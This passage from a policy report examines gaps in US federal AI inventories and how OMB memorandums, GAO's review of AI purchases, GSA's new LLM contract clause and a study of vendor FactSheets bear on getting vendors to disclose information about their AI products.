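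Das and colleagues report that reviews by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, found inconsistent and blank risk designations. These errors are especially important for commercial products, because the designation can determine whether a product gets its own entry. Brookings found that some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices, with different risk labels. Some also listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, while others did not. Both practices make product counts less reliable.

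Estimates of how much risk information is missing range from 45% to more than 85%, mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | Uses counted | What counts as missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Deployed high-impact uses | A blank answer on potential impacts | 45% |
| AI Analytics | All high-impact uses | A blank answer on a given safeguard | About 71% |
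| Brookings | Deployed high-impact uses | At least one required answer missing or "in progress" | More than 85% |

The AI Analytics figure overstates noncompliance because OMB required these answers only for deployed uses, and nearly half of the 445 were either not yet or no longer deployed. The 45% is a better estimate of how often agencies left a required question blank, and VA accounts for 94 of those 102 blanks.

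Of the 99 deployed uses with an entry in the vendor field, only five have no answer on whether people can appeal, but many of the answers are not very informative. The Justice Department entered "in progress" for all 51 of its deployed uses in this group, which include Clearview's facial recognition, a text-to-speech tool for accessibility and a cabinet that dispenses medication.

Some of the blanks may also be out of date. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt the required risk practices for high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists VA among the agencies that met the requirements. Das and colleagues report that VA filled in the risk answers for most of its uses and moved the rest to categories that didn't require those answers.

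OMB's combined file may not include such updates. The register that AI Analytics rebuilt from it in August 2026 still had more than 300 blanks for each safeguard. VA's own inventory is therefore the better source for its current risk answers, but it is unclear whether VA has added the missing vendor names there.

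## Do federal purchasing rules make vendors supply the missing information?

Federal purchasing rules help agencies get documentation, testing rights and notice of changes from AI vendors, but much depends on the terms each agency writes into its contracts. None of the rules requires an agency to publish what a vendor supplies, so the information becomes public only if OMB asks for it in the inventory.

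### The 2024 and 2025 memorandums

In autumn 2024 OMB issued memorandum M-24-18, the Biden administration's rules for buying AI. It accompanied M-24-10, which required agencies to assess, test and monitor their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses. An agency can't do this well for a purchased system if the vendor won't explain how it works. OMB therefore told agencies to use contracts to secure the necessary documentation and the right to test and monitor the system. Vendors could not train commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent.

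M-24-18 also dealt with AI that an agency might not know it was buying. OMB suggested that agencies ask bidders to disclose any AI they planned to use, and require vendors to give notice before adding AI features to a product already under contract. The inventory depends on this kind of notice because an agency can't list AI features it doesn't know about.

These terms had almost no time to take effect, because they applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum eleven days later, on April 3. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) dates their end to an executive order of January 2025. OMB had set deadlines in late 2024 for existing contracts that supported rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, so some vendors may have handed over documents before the terms ended.

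The replacement, M-25-22, keeps much of the same approach. Agencies should include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier that makes switching costly. They should also be able to evaluate a system regularly for as long as they use it. GAO notes that when agencies run independent tests, they should use data that the vendor can't see and that closely resembles what the system will process. M-25-22 also keeps the limit on training commercial models with agency data.

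M-25-22's provisions on documentation focus on high-impact uses. Agencies should determine early whether a system is likely to support such a use, and tell vendors in the solicitation what they will have to document. OMB dropped M-24-18's separate practices for biometric systems such as facial recognition, even though facial recognition is common among the high-impact systems in the inventory. It also added a preference for AI developed and produced in the United States.

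In M-25-22, OMB warns agencies that vendors may use AI that the agency didn't request. It tells agencies to consider whether a particular solicitation should require vendors to disclose such AI, but leaves the decision to them, so an agency that doesn't ask may never find out about it.

Both memorandums also use the definition of an AI system in the Advancing American AI Act, so they exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation systems. This exemption is reasonable for a spell checker. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant such as Copilot, because AI is Copilot's main function but agencies often get it as part of an ordinary office suite.

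M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after its release (from about October 2025) and extensions that agencies agree to after that date. Agencies therefore probably bought many of the systems in the 2025 inventory under contracts that neither memorandum covered.

### What GAO found when it examined purchases

GAO's review is the best evidence on how agencies buy AI in practice. Its auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at VA, and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. They analyzed 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

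The auditors chose the 13 agreements for variety, so the results may not be typical of federal purchases. The agreements date from September 2018 to February 2025, before either memorandum covered new contracts. The review therefore identifies problems the rules need to solve, but it can't show whether M-25-22 has solved them.

The auditors used the public inventories to find civilian cases, then asked officials whether each candidate involved a contract. Agency leaders also suggested one recent use that was not in the public inventory.

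Agencies acquired some AI because a vendor offered it. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not requested. Such offers can give agencies new capabilities quickly. But an agency that isn't looking for AI has little reason to negotiate AI terms, and GAO warns that without those terms, the agency runs a higher risk of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable over time. The agency may also have no right to documentation that would help it complete an inventory entry.

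Officials at the four agencies and the Commerce Department described six common difficulties:

| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding technical experts | VA staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor to help process benefit claims |
| Securing rights to data | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage-assessment model's results with federal and state partners |
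| Slow purchasing procedures | VA leaders said that a contract can take two years to award |
| Defining requirements and terms | Early contracts for Maven, a military image-analysis program, were too vague to hold vendors to weekly deliverables |
| Testing | Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet |
| Understanding prices | The Army rejected license proposals of around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year |

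These difficulties can make each other worse. FEMA wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing disaster risk. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award. OMB can tell agencies to secure testing rights, but an agency in a hurry may settle for an existing contract that lacks them.

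None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI. VA, for example, retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Staff did not document the lessons, although VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention. FEMA staff told a vendor that its damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, but they did not write this down for other FEMA offices that might use the same contract.

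OMB wants agencies to share contract language and other advice through an online repository that GSA develops. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they weren't prepared to contribute, because their policies did not require them to collect lessons. GAO reviewed policies in effect in September 2025, three months before agencies had to update them to comply with M-25-22, so some may have improved since. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons. The repository is for federal buyers, however, so the public would still have to rely on the inventory.

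### Rules for buying language models

Additional rules apply to buying large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB issued guidance for carrying out the order, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025.

The order is mainly about political bias, but OMB's guidance also tells agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, help material for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a summary document such as a model card. A model card typically describes how a developer trained and tested a model and what the model is suited for. OMB used to ask for similar information in the inventory but stopped. Large developers already publish such documents for their main models, so the guidance may make more difference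 for smaller vendors.

The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance under the order in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Anything defense vendors disclose as a result will not appear in the inventory, which excludes the department's AI.

### The GSA contract clause

GSA's new contract clause goes further than the memorandums because it binds vendors directly. Since July 2025, OMB has directed agencies to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, so GSA's standard terms can apply across much of the government.

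GSA published a first draft of the clause in March 2026 and a revision in June. It issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, a standing exception to its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use the clause immediately, although its official start date was October 19, and they may add it to existing contracts.

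The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, an office tool with an LLM inside it or a similar product, provided the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The main duties to inform the government come from Will's reporting and from the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026):

- Within seven days, contractors must report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes outputs worse or less truthful.
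- Within 72 hours, they must report a material violation of the clause.
- They must provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model.
- On request, they must provide documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of a model at any time. This is a substantial improvement for an agency that currently has no testing rights.

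The clause still doesn't require vendors to supply much of the information the inventory lacks. It covers only LLMs, so it would not apply to NEC's facial recognition, license-plate readers, or most of the other specialized systems among the high-impact entries. The seven-day notice is for changes that make a model worse, so a vendor might not have to report a new capability, such as the web search that Copilot Chat gained at VA, unless it also weakened safeguards or performance.

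GSA also dropped a broader disclosure rule. The March draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final clause generally does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally. If a consulting firm used a chatbot to help write a report for an agency, the clause would not normally require the firm to disclose it.

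### The dispute over the clause

Technology companies made their main objections to the June draft. Palantir argued that a company that runs an AI platform can't be responsible for everything a third party's model does. It also argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. Nvidia objected that the draft placed duties on publishers of open models, who may never receive government data and may have no relationship with the government. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

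The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, made a similar argument about disclosure. It said contractors that resell or host someone else's model generally can't force the developer to reveal the intermediate steps behind an output, and can't stop the developer's staff from reviewing content.

GSA accepted some of this. Under the final clause, subcontractors take on its duties only if they handle government data, which addresses much of Nvidia's objection. Contractors also don't have to pass on the foreign-control restrictions for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the model itself. This exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

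Palantir's objection is harder to resolve. A platform company may know little about how another company trained its model, but the agency usually has no contract with that other company. If the platform company doesn't have to get the information, it is unclear who would.

GAO's interviews support the case for a standard clause. Officials at every agency in the review said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that vetted contract terms would help. VA staff wanted government-wide language on information security. If GSA builds good terms into its shared contracts, agencies that are short of time or expertise will get them automatically. Such terms might have prevented FEMA's problem with testing.

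Some early critics now think the balance is about right. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the final version a significant improvement that gives government data stronger protection. He still worried that officials could use its language on accuracy and objectivity to pressure vendors politically. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what the government meant by "unsolicited ideological content", which it may also test for. Both spoke to FedScoop (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

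### Do vendors give useful answers?

Requiring vendors to provide documentation is useful only if the documents are informative. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, made up mainly of state and local governments, created the form and keeps a public registry of the answers.

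The study covers 39 completed FactSheets, including some that are not public. Two researchers used a published scoring guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology to separately score how much information each contained, from 1 (little or none) to 3 (substantial), and then settled their disagreements. The study also includes interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

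Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 FactSheets got the lowest score and 10 got the middle score. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods".

Answers about testing also lacked detail. Twenty-one FactSheets had no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers had no good way to compare products.

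The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors often saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise. They also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records laws. Many build on models from companies such as OpenAI, so they don't know the details of the training data. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better for starting a conversation than as an evaluation, and they recommend combining it with independent audits, pilots or testing.

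Federal agencies may get better answers because they can make documentation a condition of a contract and receive it privately, whereas the FactSheet is voluntary and usually public. They also have more buying power than a city. The vendor employees interviewed all worked at companies with 200 people or fewer, and a company the size of Microsoft can more easily produce detailed documentation.

Other problems would carry over to federal purchasing. Federal vendors also build on other companies' models, and they too may worry about public records requests. The GSA clause may let them withhold some details. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft excluded trade secrets from the documentation duties. Federal buyers also have too few experts who could spot an uninformative answer.

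The vendors in the sample had volunteered for a program meant to promote transparency, so they may have been more forthcoming than average. GAO or an inspector general could fairly easily check whether federal agencies do better by collecting the documents that vendors have supplied under M-25-22 and the GSA clause and scoring them in the same way.
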